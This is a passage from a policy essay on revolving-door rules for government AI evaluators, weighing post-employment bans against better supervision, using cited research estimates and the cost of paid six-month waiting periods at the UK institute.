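A longer ban on contact with the former agency would probably do little good or harm. *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* summarizes research in which Kalmenovitz and colleagues used a model based on federal pay data to estimate the effects of several policies.

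| Change to the present one-year restriction | Leniency | Supply of people to government |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it | up 1.7% | up 0.2% |
| Extend it to two years | down 0.5% | down 0.13% |
| Keep it, and double the chance of catching and reprimanding leniency | down 50% | down 4.1% |

Better supervision reduces recruitment more than the longer ban does, but it also reduces leniency far more. In a team of 100, the loss would be about four people. For each 1% of recruits lost, better supervision reduces leniency by about 12%, compared with about 4% for the longer ban. These estimates are for the federal government as a whole. The longer ban does so little partly because staff can avoid it by keeping their pay below the threshold.

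A ban on working for developers would cost evaluators much more. Two years at the federal pay limit already cost someone who left a $500,000 job about $600,000. If the ban then kept them for a year in a job that paid no more than the government did, the loss would rise to about $900,000. Many people would refuse to become evaluators on those terms. Those who accepted would tend to have no prospect of a job at a developer, and they may not be the best evaluators. Tabakovic and Wollmann found favouritism, but they warn against concluding that governments should restrict later jobs, because restrictions can put talented people off and the hope of a good job may make staff work harder.

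The right rule also depends on the job. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) makes this argument about government agencies generally. American law, for example, bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank for a year after leaving government if they had continuing responsibility for it. An evaluation team could use a narrower rule that makes only the people who led a test or approved its report wait before joining the developer they evaluated. People with detailed knowledge of a rival's unreleased models might also have to wait.

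A six-month restriction would probably be long enough in most cases. Openly downloadable models trail closed ones by only a few months on cyber tasks, so knowledge of what a rival's newest model can do soon becomes outdated. Knowledge of a weakness in its safeguards may stay useful longer, which would justify an extra restriction on work that draws on it.

The government should pay people while they wait to join a developer. British rules already allow this, though departments must first try to find the person other work and consult the Cabinet Office. If 50 technical staff left the UK institute each year and 15 of them had to wait six months on the top salary of £145,000, the cost would be about £1.1 million, or 1.6% of the institute's budget. The cost would be lower in practice because most staff earn less. A second evaluator could also rerun part of each important test and read the transcripts.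 This would catch careless work as well as favouritism, and nobody would have to guess where a colleague hopes to work next.
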